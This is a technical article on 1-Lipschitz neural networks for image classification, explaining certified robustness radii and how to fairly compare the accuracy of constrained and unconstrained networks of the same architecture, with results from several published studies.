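# The accuracy cost of built-in Lipschitz constraints: comparing constrained and unconstrained neural networks of the same architecture

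## Lipschitz constants, certificates and 1-Lipschitz networks

A neural network that classifies images computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. For most trained networks, an attacker can find a change to the image that is too small for a person to see but alters the prediction. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. Many proposed defences failed once someone wrote a better procedure for finding such examples. A Lipschitz constraint is a defence that limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes. From that limit and the scores, one can calculate a distance from the input within which the prediction provably stays the same.

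The guarantee is reputed to reduce accuracy. To measure this effect, researchers usually train two networks with the same number of layers and the same layer widths, one with the constraint built in and one without, and compare their accuracy on test images. The accuracy gap is the difference in percentage points. Interpreting it requires knowing how the guarantee works and how a network must be built to provide it.

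### From the Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The bars denote Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If L is 3, a change of length 0.1 in the input moves the output by at most 0.3. A 1-Lipschitz network has a constant of at most 1. The constant applies to the network's scores, because the predicted class jumps at decision boundaries and so has no finite Lipschitz constant.

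The other ingredient is the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose that a change δ to the input moves the leading score by a and some rival's score by b. Both numbers are entries in the vector of score changes, whose length is at most L‖δ‖, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². The rival gains b − a on the leader. Since (b − a)² never exceeds 2(a² + b²), the gain is at most √2·L‖δ‖. The rival started at least one margin behind, and it cannot catch up while √2·L‖δ‖ is smaller than the margin. Hence

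certified radius = margin / (L√2).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the certificate in this form. The factor √2 is the best possible when only L is known. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) gives the worst case, in which the highest score falls by half the margin, another rises by the same amount, and the rest don't change.

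For a 1-Lipschitz network, a margin of 0.5 therefore certifies a radius of 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35. The most common test radius for these methods is 36/255, or about 0.141 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, and certifying it requires a margin of about 0.20. This small radius covers a change of 36 levels out of 255 in one colour channel of one pixel, or about two-thirds of a level in each of the 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image if the change is spread evenly.

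Some networks bound the Lipschitz constant of each score separately by L, with no joint bound on the score vector. These bounds allow a perturbation δ to lower the top score by L‖δ‖ and raise another by the same amount, so the certified radius is the margin divided by 2L. With L = 1, a margin of 0.5 certifies a radius of only 0.25, and a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 0.28.

The two divisors come from the last layer of the network. The difference between two scores depends on the difference between two rows of the final weight matrix, so the exact divisor for a pair of classes is the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer times the length of the row difference. For two rows of length 1, that length is √2 if they are perpendicular and can be anything up to 2 if they may point in any direction. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021)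 lets the rows point in any direction because keeping a hundred of them mutually perpendicular for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, hinders learning. It then computes the actual row difference for every pair. As a result, certified radii are comparable across papers, but raw margins often are not.

The certificate is even simpler to compute with two classes. Many binary networks have a single output f(x) whose sign is the prediction, and if such a network is 1-Lipschitz, its certificate is |f(x)|. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) uses this certificate.

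### Clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy at a radius ε is the share that it classifies correctly and for which no change of length up to ε alters the prediction. Researchers care most about robust accuracy, but in general they can't compute it for a network of useful size, because deciding exactly whether such a change exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. They instead report a lower and an upper bound on it.

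Certified robust accuracy (CRA) is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. For a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, these are the correctly classified inputs whose margin is at least L√2·ε. CRA is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because every certified input is provably robust but some robust inputs are not certified. The certificate assumes that the scores move against the prediction as fast as L permits, and near a particular image they may move more slowly.

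Accuracy under attack, by contrast, can overestimate robustness. The tester searches for adversarial examples within ε of each input and counts the inputs for which the search finds none. Finding one proves that the input is not robust, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is, since a better search might have succeeded.

Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, reported all three numbers for a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy was 72.16%. Accuracy was 64.12% under projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the network's loss. CRA at 36/255 was 58.26%. If the attack used the same radius, as the rest of their CIFAR-10 evaluation did, the true robust accuracy was between 58.26% and 64.12%,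 because some images withstood the attack but could not be certified.

The upper figure is only as reliable as the attack used to obtain it. Clean accuracy on the first 100 test images was 78.40%. One of the other attacks that Li and colleagues tried did not lower accuracy on these images at all, while another reduced it to 71%. Someone who ran only the weaker attack would have concluded that the network was perfectly robust on them.

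The lower figure is reliable only if the certifying program is correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports exploitable errors in the reference code of an established Lipschitz method. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the paper's demonstrations, in which the code certified 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at a radius of 1.58. Attacks found more adversarial examples inside that radius than that percentage allows.

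### Why an ordinary network's own bound is of little use

Any ordinary feed-forward network has a finite Lipschitz constant, so in principle one could train it without constraints and certify it afterwards. But computing the constant exactly is NP-hard. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is easier to compute, but it is only an upper bound.

If one function stretches distances by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most 3, the two in sequence stretch them by at most 6. A linear layer, which maps x to Wx + b, has a constant equal to the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value: the greatest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. The bias b shifts everything equally and drops out. ReLU, the standard activation function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, has constant 1. For a plain stack of such layers this gives

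L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₖ‖.

The inequality is correct, but the bound is exact only if each layer's largest change arrives in the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next halves the first and doubles the second, each has norm 2 and the product bound is 4. But the two layers together return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With fifty such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1, while the bound is about 10³⁰.

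Trained networks behave similarly. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) compared the product bound of ResNet50, a common 50-layer image network, with a lower bound, the steepest slope they found on ImageNet photographs. The product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. Even before training it was around 10²⁷, so a margin of 10 would certify a radius below 10⁻²⁶. They argue that the true Lipschitz constant is much closer to the lower bound, at least near real data. When they mixed the steepest images with one another to search for steeper slopes, the slopes they found were less than twice as steep.

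Depth is not required for the trouble to show. Tsuzuku and colleagues took a small convolutional network, trained it normally, and split the slack in its certificates into stages. The computed bound exceeded their estimate of the true global constant by a factor of 39.9. Going from the global constant to the local one around each image accounted for a further 1.13, and from there to the nearest adversarial example that an attack could find, 1.82. The median certified radius came out at 0.012, against a median of 0.97 for the attacks. Nearly all of the loss came from the product bound. (Their estimates of the true constants are themselves lower bounds, so some of the 39.9 may belong to the other stages.)

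The best-known tighter bound, LipSDP, uses the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1, which the product bound ignores, but it requires solving a large optimisation problem. In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) describe LipSDP as the least conservative bound available in polynomial time, but say it does not scale to the deep and wide networks used in practice. Their own formulas fall between the product bound and LipSDP in both tightness and the computation they require.

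Even with a perfect bound, the ordinary network could certify only small radii, because its decision boundary is close to the data. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. No method can certify a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) for that image, since there is an adversarial example at half that distance. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

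### Building a network with constant 1

If each layer is 1-Lipschitz, the product bound is 1, so the whole network is guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz at any depth, without a separate estimate afterwards. Considering only the constant 1 loses no generality, because multiplying the final scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by K makes it K-Lipschitz.

The simplest way to make a linear layer 1-Lipschitz is spectral normalisation, which divides the weight matrix W by its spectral norm. Power iteration estimates this norm by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by W and its transpose until the vector settles in the direction that W stretches most. If the iteration stops too early, the estimate is too small, so the normalised matrix has a norm slightly above 1 and the certified radii are too large. Brau and colleagues single out this hazard.

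Spectral normalisation's second weakness, which matters more for accuracy, is that it fixes only the largest singular value at 1 and lets the others be smaller. Signals shrink in the directions with small singular values, and the shrinkage compounds across layers. A signal that keeps 90% of its length at each layer keeps about 12% after twenty. The network is then far less sensitive than its constant of 1 permits. This reduces its margins, and the certificate doesn't compensate because it still divides them by 1. Li and colleagues found that, after training, spectral normalisation had pushed many of one layer's singular values to zero. On CIFAR-10, with the same architecture, the spectrally normalised network reached 67.51% clean accuracy and 53.64% CRA, compared with the 72.16% and 58.26% already quoted for the network whose layers had all singular values at 1.

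Layers of the latter kind are orthogonal: they preserve the length of every input. (A layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot do that, and the best it can manage is never to lengthen anything.) A standard method for producing them is Björck orthogonalisation, which starts from an ordinary matrix A and repeats the step

A ← A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)),

where I is the identity matrix. The step leaves the singular directions alone and replaces each singular value s by s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. The program first rescales A, usually by spectral normalisation, so that no singular value starts above 1. If the rescaling is a little off, the iteration repairs the error, since a value of 1.05 goes to 0.996 in one step. Very small values are slower, because each step multiplies them by only about 1.5. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz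 Function Approximation*, found that around 15 steps usually suffice; to save time they ran two or three at each training step and 15 or more at the end. All the steps are differentiable, so training adjusts the original unconstrained matrix and the network uses the orthogonal one.

Other constructions reach an orthogonal matrix by formula. The Cayley transform takes any square matrix B, forms A = B − Bᵀ, and returns

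Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Because Aᵀ = −A, the transpose of Q is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). The factors of QᵀQ commute and cancel to give the identity, so Q is orthogonal for any B. In two dimensions, A has one free parameter, a, and Q is a rotation by 2 arctan(a). No finite a produces a half-turn, and in general the transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1.

Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, extended the method to convolutions, the layers that slide a small filter across an image. Making the filter orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal, so they use a Fourier transform to break the convolution into one small matrix for each spatial frequency, then apply the Cayley formula to each matrix. Brau and colleagues tabulate ten constructions of 1-Lipschitz layers but decline to rank them, saying that the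 right choice depends on memory, computing budget, architecture and target radius.

The choice of activation function also matters. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it sets negative values to zero and loses the information in them. Anil and colleagues proved that if a single-output network has weight matrices of norm at most 1, an activation such as ReLU, and a slope of 1 almost everywhere, then it is linear. A nonlinear network of this kind must therefore have a slope below the allowed maximum of 1 for some inputs.

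Their remedy was GroupSort, which sorts values where ReLU would discard them. The version in common use, GroupSort2 (also called MaxMin), works on neighbouring pairs:

(a, b) → (max(a, b), min(a, b)).

Some papers put the smaller value first, which makes no difference. Sorting preserves a vector's length because it only rearranges the entries, but it is not linear because the rearrangement depends on the input. For example, a network can compute |x| by mapping x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting it, subtracting the smaller entry from the larger, and dividing by √2. The result has a slope of magnitude 1 on both sides of zero. If ReLU replaces the sort and the entries are added instead of subtracted, the result is |x|/2, which has half the permitted slope. With suitable limits on the weights, networks that use sorting can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

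Batch normalisation and the usual residual connections also need replacing. Batch normalisation divides each channel by its standard deviation, which can multiply distances by any amount, and a residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which can double them. In *Orthogonium*, a software library of 1-Lipschitz components, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) use a normalisation that subtracts the mean without changing the variance, and residual connections that take a weighted average of input and output. While testing published components, they found an activation function that lacked a factor of 1/√2 and was therefore √2-Lipschitz. In a network with ten such layers, the bound would be wrong by a factor of 32.

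### Being certifiable and being robust

A 1-Lipschitz constraint makes a network certifiable, meaning that a program can compute a radius around each input within which the prediction stays fixed. The constraint does not by itself make the network robust, because the radius depends on the margin, which can be tiny even when the Lipschitz constant is 1.

Béthune and colleagues observe that dividing any ordinary network's scores by an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant produces a 1-Lipschitz network. The division preserves the order of the scores, so the new network makes the same predictions with the same accuracy and is fooled by the same adversarial examples. Its certificates are correct, but if the bound was the product bound of a ResNet50 they are useless, because the division has shrunk every margin by dozens of orders of magnitude. Even a margin of 0.001 in a 1-Lipschitz network certifies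 a radius of only 0.0007. The smallest possible change to an ordinary 8-bit image, one level in one channel of one pixel, has length 0.0039, so the certificate rules out only changes that cannot occur.

Conversely, Brau and colleagues point out that a network trained with aggressive augmentation (random alterations of its training images) may be hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it. The ResNet-56 with a margin of 10.2 is neither robust at that image nor usefully certifiable. The size of the margin doesn't show this, because a margin can be interpreted only relative to how fast it can shrink as the input changes.

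A certificate also does not show that the prediction is right. A network that misclassifies an image by a large margin can certify a large radius within which it stays wrong. CRA therefore counts only correct predictions. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, but on ten equally common classes its clean accuracy and its CRA at every radius are both 10%. To raise CRA, a network must classify more images correctly by a large margin without exceeding a fixed limit on slope, which is why 1-Lipschitz networks are usually trained with losses that reward large margins.

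## What is held equal when a constrained and an unconstrained network are compared

A matched comparison is between a 1-Lipschitz network and an unconstrained network with the same number of layers and the same layer widths, counting only layers with weights. The width of a convolution is its number of output channels, and the width of a dense layer, in which every output depends on every input, is its number of outputs.

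This definition fixes little more than the sizes of the weight arrays. The two networks can still differ in what comes between the weight layers, how the weights may vary, how long they train, and what loss they train with, and any of these differences can change the accuracy.

### Three pairs of networks, layer by layer

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, describe their networks in enough detail to check the definition against them. Their constrained networks are optimal transport neural networks (OTNNs), meaning 1-Lipschitz networks trained with the hKR loss. For a network with one output f(x) and labels y = ±1, the hKR loss on one example is

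−y f(x) + λ max(0, m − y f(x)).

The first term comes from optimal transport and rewards a higher score on the correct side without limit. The second is a hinge term, weighted by λ, that penalises examples whose score falls short of a margin m.

For FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, both networks have eleven convolutions and one dense layer. The convolutions have widths of 96 (four layers), 192 (four) and 384 (three). For CelebA, photographs of celebrities' faces with 22 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling", both have thirteen convolutions, which widen from 16 to 128 channels, and dense layers of 256, 256 and 22 outputs. The output sizes agree in every row of both layer tables. For ImageNet, and for a two-class set of cats and dogs, Serrurier and colleagues used two versions of ResNet50. The other parts of the networks differ:

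| Part | Constrained network | Unconstrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Spectral normalisation and Björck orthogonalisation | No restriction |
| Activation | GroupSort2 | ReLU |
| Normalisation | None for FashionMNIST and CelebA; mean subtraction in ResNet50 | Batch normalisation |
| Pooling | Scaled global average (FashionMNIST); L2 norm (CelebA); invertible downsampling and scaled L2 norm (ResNet50) | Global average (FashionMNIST); average (CelebA); maximum and global average (ResNet50) |
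| Residual connections (ResNet50 only) | A 1-Lipschitz form of addition | Plain addition |
| Loss | hKR | Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification |
| ImageNet training | 40 passes through the training images (epochs) | Pretrained model supplied with TensorFlow |

The constraint forces only some of these differences. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot contain batch normalisation or plain residual addition, but an unconstrained network could use GroupSort2, L2-norm pooling or mean subtraction. Serrurier and colleagues gave their unconstrained network the standard parts instead, which makes it a realistic baseline but means that the accuracy gap also reflects differences the constraint does not require.

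Changing only the loss can shift a network's accuracy by more than most gaps between constrained and unconstrained networks. On FashionMNIST, reweighting the multi-class hKR loss, with λ and m unchanged, raised the constrained network's accuracy by more than 16 points.

The ResNet50 pair also departs slightly from equal width. After its first convolution, the standard network shrinks the image by keeping the largest value in each neighbourhood, and 64 channels enter the first residual block. The constrained network moves each two-by-two patch of pixels into separate channels, which loses no information but sends 256 channels into the block. Both networks have about 25 million parameters. (The published table gives the last stage of the constrained network 256 and 1,024 channels, half the standard numbers. The stated output of 2,048 channels and the parameter total suggest a copying error.)

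ImageNet is the weakest match, because Serrurier and colleagues trained only the constrained network, an OTNN. They trained it for 40 epochs with the Adam optimiser and their own schedule. The unconstrained network was a TensorFlow model that someone else had trained, with settings chosen for an ordinary ResNet50. The eight-point gap therefore includes any effect of differences between the two training recipes.

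The shared architecture may also suit one network better than the other. ResNet50 was developed for unconstrained training, where residual connections keep gradients from vanishing as they pass back through many layers. Orthogonal layers already preserve gradients. Béthune and colleagues argue that residual connections are less useful in such networks and can do harm, because averaging two branches of slope 1 gives a slope below 1 unless their gradients coincide. If the gradients are perpendicular, the averaged gradient has length 0.71. For this reason, they used plain stacks of convolutions. A comparison on ResNet50 may therefore show a larger accuracy gap than one on an architecture designed for constrained training.

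### Equal width is not equal freedom

Two weight matrices of the same size can differ greatly in how freely training may set them. An unconstrained n by n matrix has n² free parameters. An orthogonal matrix Q must satisfy QᵀQ = I. This looks like n² conditions, but QᵀQ is symmetric, so the entries above the diagonal repeat those below it and only n(n+1)/2 conditions are distinct. What remains is

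n² − n(n+1)/2 = n(n−1)/2.

The CelebA networks contain a square layer of this kind, the dense layer that maps 256 values to 256 values. The unconstrained version has 65,536 free weights. Orthogonality imposes 32,896 conditions on the constrained version and leaves 32,640 free parameters, just under half.

The Cayley transform gives the same count. It builds Q from a matrix A = B − Bᵀ, which has zeros on its diagonal and whose entries below the diagonal are the negatives of those above. The n(n−1)/2 entries above the diagonal therefore determine A.

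The singular value decomposition splits any n×n matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along each axis, and another rotation or reflection. These have n(n−1)/2, n and n(n−1)/2 parameters, which add up to n². An orthogonal matrix does no stretching, so the two rotations merge into one, leaving n(n−1)/2 parameters. An unconstrained layer can amplify a useful direction a hundredfold and suppress a useless one, while an orthogonal layer passes both on at full strength. The selection then has to happen in the activations and in layers that reduce the number of values.

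Published parameter counts usually don't show this difference. The software stores the matrix as it was before orthogonalisation, so both versions of the layer appear to have 65,536 weights. The figure of 25 million parameters for each of the two ResNet50 networks is this kind of count.

Layers with fewer outputs than inputs lose much less freedom. If the rows of a matrix with m outputs and n inputs (m ≤ n) are perpendicular and have length 1, the matrix has mn − m(m+1)/2 free parameters. The first dense layer of the CelebA network maps 3,840 values to 256, so it loses 32,896 of its 983,040 free parameters, or 3.3%.

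Counting free parameters is more complicated for convolutions. Béthune and colleagues used DEEL.LIP, the same software library as Serrurier and colleagues, and describe its convolutions as bounded but not exactly orthogonal. The library reshapes the filters into a matrix and orthogonalises it. For a 3-by-3 convolution from 128 channels to 128, the matrix is 128 by 1,152, and orthogonalising it removes only 5.6% of its free parameters. But the resulting convolution can still shrink some signals, so the layer loses some sensitivity.

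The bound itself can be approximate. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020), who introduced the hKR loss in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, correct for the overlap of filter positions by an average factor. They say that this does not give a strict upper bound, though it behaved well in their tests. Béthune and colleagues measured Lipschitz constants above 1 with another published type of orthogonal convolution. A comparison should therefore include a check that the constrained network satisfies its bound.

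The activation function also affects how many combinations of states a layer of a given width can have. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a layer of 256 has up to 2²⁵⁶ combinations. GroupSort2 either swaps or keeps the order of each pair, so the same width gives at most 2¹²⁸. No trained network comes near these limits, and neither they nor the parameter counts translate directly into accuracy. Unconstrained networks have redundant parameters too. For example, batch normalisation cancels the overall scale of each row of weights before it, which makes 256 of the 65,536 parameters in the square layer redundant.

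A square orthogonal layer needs a width of 363 to have as many free parameters as an unconstrained layer of width 256, an increase by a factor of about √2. Serrurier and colleagues also trained an OTNN version of ResNet50 with 1.5 times as many channels in its hidden layers, which doubled the stored parameters to about 50 million. They presented it as a larger model, but by free parameters it is at least as large as the ordinary ResNet50. Its accuracy gap on ImageNet was five points, compared with eight for the OTNN without the extra channels.

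### Other things one could hold equal

Comparing networks of the same shape shows how replacing the parts of a given design with 1-Lipschitz ones affects accuracy, but other questions require matching the networks in other ways.

When memory is limited, the natural choice is to equalise stored parameters. This favours the unconstrained network, because all of its stored parameters can vary freely. Equalising free parameters instead favours the constrained network, which has to be made wider to reach the same count. This second comparison tests whether orthogonality reduces accuracy by more than the loss of free parameters would explain.

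Comparing networks at equal training time suits someone with a fixed computing budget. It usually favours the unconstrained network, but how much depends on the implementation. Serrurier and colleagues report that OTNNs take three to six times as long to train. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025), 1-Lipschitz layers added only 9.6% to the running time of an image network on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Orthogonalisation acts on the weights, not the images, so it takes a smaller share of the running time as the number of images per training step rises. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, by Prach, Brau, Buttazzo and Lampert (2024), used equal training time to compare constrained layers with one another.

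Training two networks for the same number of epochs does not equalize their training time or ensure that both have finished learning. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained an unconstrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, which they considered enough for it to converge, and its constrained counterparts for about 2,200. If they had stopped the constrained networks at 100 epochs, part of the accuracy gap would have come from unfinished training. The longer training brought those networks nearer their final accuracy, but it meant that the comparison did not hold training compute equal.

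Equal tuning effort means giving each kind of network the same number of trials to find good settings, which shows what a practitioner starting afresh could expect. This differs from giving both networks the same settings, because a learning rate that works well for one network can severely impair another's training. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (Prach and Lampert, 2023) used learning rates of about 0.025, 0.1 and 0.4 for three types of 1-Lipschitz layer, a sixteenfold range among constrained networks alone. Béthune and colleagues halved the learning rate whenever they doubled the temperature, the factor by which their cross-entropy loss multiplies the scores.

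The constrained network also has more settings to tune. In the experiments of Serrurier and colleagues, the hKR margin m ranged from 0.05 on ImageNet to 18 on the cats and dogs dataset, and λ ranged from 5 to 500. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such settings, so the same number of trials covers a smaller share of the constrained network's possible settings. Ordinary networks also have good defaults from decades of work.

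Even an identical data pipeline may favour one of the networks. Prach and Lampert observe that 1-Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising from it. Unconstrained networks fit easily and can overfit, so random alterations of the training images tend to help them more. Serrurier and colleagues used such alterations on CelebA but not on FashionMNIST, where leaving them out probably favoured the constrained network.

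Sometimes the methods being compared cannot share an architecture. In *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) judged their 1-Lipschitz layers too different from earlier ones to compare on the same architecture. They retrained one rival method in their own training setting, reproduced the best reported model of another, and copied published figures for an improved version of the first method because its code was not yet available. They therefore applied three different standards of fairness within one set of results.

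Comparing the best network of each kind doesn't require the two to have the same architecture. It shows how much accuracy is currently lost in exchange for the guarantee, which is what matters to someone choosing a system to deploy. But it strongly favours unconstrained networks, because far more people have worked on them, and the result changes whenever either kind improves. It also can't explain the accuracy gap, because the two networks may have almost nothing in common.

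A comparison can also hold accuracy equal and measure another property, such as robustness. This avoids comparing a robust network with a fragile one on accuracy alone. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) takes two small networks that are both about 45% accurate on CIFAR-10 but have different Lipschitz bounds, and measures their accuracy under increasingly strong adversarial attacks. The network with the lower bound loses accuracy more slowly.

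A constrained architecture also has no single accuracy, because its loss settings determine the balance between clean and certified accuracy. Béthune and colleagues conclude that a single training run with fixed settings is not enough to compare two architectures properly. They recommend comparing Pareto fronts, the sets of networks that no other network beats on one measure without losing on the other. This works well for constrained networks, but an unconstrained network has no useful certificate and therefore no front to compare.

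A matched comparison therefore requires choosing a point on the constrained network's front. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses a high temperature to make the constrained network as accurate as possible, because it aims to compare what the two kinds of network can express. A constrained network with the same layers but tuned for certified accuracy would show a larger accuracy gap.

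### Changing one thing at a time

A factorial design could show which differences cause the gap. A full one trains a network for every combination of the factors under study. Suppose the factors are the constraint (on or off), the loss (cross-entropy or hKR), the activation (ReLU or GroupSort2) and the normalisation (batch normalisation or mean subtraction), with everything else fixed. This gives 16 combinations. The usual matched comparison trains only two of them, which differ in all four factors, so it cannot show how much each factor contributes to the gap.

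Half of the 16 combinations are unusable. Batch normalisation breaks the Lipschitz bound, which rules out four. Using the hKR loss without a constraint rules out another four, because once an unconstrained network classifies its training images correctly, it can lower the loss without limit by scaling up its scores. Béthune and colleagues note that training then diverges.

The remaining eight still contain a path from the ordinary network to the OTNN that changes one factor at a time:

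1. Start with an unconstrained network that uses cross-entropy, ReLU and batch normalisation.
2. Replace batch normalisation with mean subtraction.
3. Replace ReLU with GroupSort2.
4. Constrain the weights.
5. Replace cross-entropy with hKR.

The four changes in accuracy add up to the whole gap, and the constraint alone causes the change at step 4. The cross-entropy temperature needs tuning at that step because a 1-Lipschitz network, unlike an unconstrained one, cannot enlarge its scores during training.

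The order of the steps also matters. Anil and colleagues' theorem on ReLU concerns networks with bounded weights, so GroupSort2 should help more after the constraint is added than before. Running steps 3 and 4 in both orders would measure that interaction. A plain hinge loss has a minimum for both kinds of network, so the experimenter could use it as a margin-based loss with and without the constraint.

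Several studies have covered parts of such a design. In 2020, Serrurier and colleagues compared four constrained classifiers. One used ReLU and cross-entropy, and the other three used norm-preserving activations with cross-entropy, hinge loss and hKR respectively. Comparing the two cross-entropy classifiers shows the effect of the activation, and comparing the three norm-preserving ones shows the effect of the loss. But the only unconstrained network was trained on adversarial examples, so no two networks differ only in the constraint.

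Béthune and colleagues varied the loss and its settings more thoroughly, on one small constrained network with 0.4 million parameters, and otherwise changed only the learning rate. In their separate experiment on FashionMNIST, wider networks had higher accuracy and better certificates, so a gap measured at one width may not hold at another.

Chiron and colleagues trained an unconstrained ResNet-18 and constrained versions with eight Lipschitz bounds from 1 to 128, all with cross-entropy and the same optimiser. To set a bound L, they multiplied each of the 18 layers on the main path by L^(1/18), which is 1.31 when L is 128. The constrained networks' clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 63.14% at L = 1 to 88.55% at L = 128. The unconstrained network reached 92.95%, so the gap for this one architecture ranges from 29.8 points to 4.4, depending on L.

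This comparison does not quite isolate the constraint. Multiplying the scores by a constant has the same effect on cross-entropy as changing the temperature, as Chiron and colleagues explain, so their experiment varies both the loss and the bound. Even at L = 128, the weights are still orthogonal up to a common factor. The last 4.4 points could come from that restriction or from a bound that is still too tight. They could also come from GroupSort2, mean subtraction, L2-norm pooling and averaged residual connections, which the unconstrained network lacks.

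*Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) studies networks that apply the same layer repeatedly until the output settles, and it limits the Lipschitz constant to make them settle faster. It starts from the constrained network and removes one constraint at a time while keeping the others, so it cannot show how the constraints interact. On CIFAR-10, removing only the constraint on the convolutions raised test accuracy, which is good evidence that constrained convolutions reduce accuracy somewhat in that model. Restoring only standard normalisation made the network settle much more slowly and gave the longest running time.

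### Gaps of one or two points

A small accuracy gap can be largely due to chance, including chance in the choice of test images. At an accuracy of 90% on 10,000 images, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. If two networks made their errors independently, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 0.42 points and a 95% margin of error of about 0.8. The true uncertainty is usually smaller, because both networks are tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Calculating it requires knowing how many images each network gets right and the other gets wrong, which papers rarely report.

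Training adds more variation because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. Chiron and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network three times and found standard deviations of 0.20 points for the unconstrained network and between 0.06 and 0.22 points for networks with the fixed bounds they tabulate. If each network has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.28 points. Averaging three runs of each network reduces this to 0.16. Single runs would then be enough to show a gap of two points, but not a gap of half a point. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, Chiron and colleagues ran each experiment once because of the computation required.

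Serrurier and colleagues report a single accuracy for each network. On FashionMNIST, the two accuracies differ by at most 0.1 points, or ten images out of 10,000, which is far too few to tell which network is better. On the cat and dog images, the accuracies are given as whole percentages two points apart, so the unrounded gap could be anywhere from one to three points.

Repeated runs cannot correct for a badly tuned baseline. If a better learning rate would raise the unconstrained network's accuracy by two points, every run at the wrong rate will miss those two points, and the average will look precise even though it is too low. People who propose a constrained network have more reason to tune it than to tune the unconstrained baseline, which tends to make published gaps too small. The gap can instead be too large when the baseline is a downloaded model with a mature training recipe and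 the constrained network has had less tuning.

Chiron and colleagues reduced this problem by training every network with an optimiser that needs no learning-rate schedule. They also tried two alternative losses on the unconstrained network, and each changed its clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The choice of loss is therefore unlikely to have weakened their baseline, but longer training or different augmentation might still improve it. Testing this would require searching those settings with equal effort for both kinds of network, choosing the best on validation images kept apart from the test set, and then repeating the chosen runs with new random seeds.

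## Results on FashionMNIST, CelebA, Cat vs Dog and ImageNet

In *When adversarial attacks become interpretable counterfactual explanations*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) compared OTNNs with unconstrained networks on FashionMNIST and CelebA. The version published at NeurIPS in December 2023, retitled *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, also includes the two-class Cat vs Dog set and ImageNet, which has about a million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

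Their main subject was explanation: whether the gradient of an OTNN shows people which parts of an image the classifier relies on. They deal with accuracy in one paragraph and two appendix tables, and conclude that OTNNs "achieve comparable results to unconstrained ones". These are the results:

| Dataset | Unconstrained network | OTNN |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 88.5% | 88.6% (72.2% with an older loss) |
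| CelebA, average over 22 labels | Recognises 76% of positives and 94% of negatives | Recognises 82% of positives and 81% of negatives |
| Cat vs Dog | 98% | 96% |
| ImageNet | 75% | 67% (70% with twice the parameters) |

### FashionMNIST

On FashionMNIST, the OTNN matches the unconstrained network's accuracy only when trained with the newer loss. With the multi-class loss that Serrurier and colleagues had proposed earlier, it reached 72.2%, 16.3 points below the unconstrained network. That earlier loss treats the ten-class problem as ten yes-or-no problems, so each image contributes one term for its true class and nine for the wrong ones. The newer loss gives the true class as much weight as all the wrong classes together, and concentrates on the wrong classes with the highest scores.

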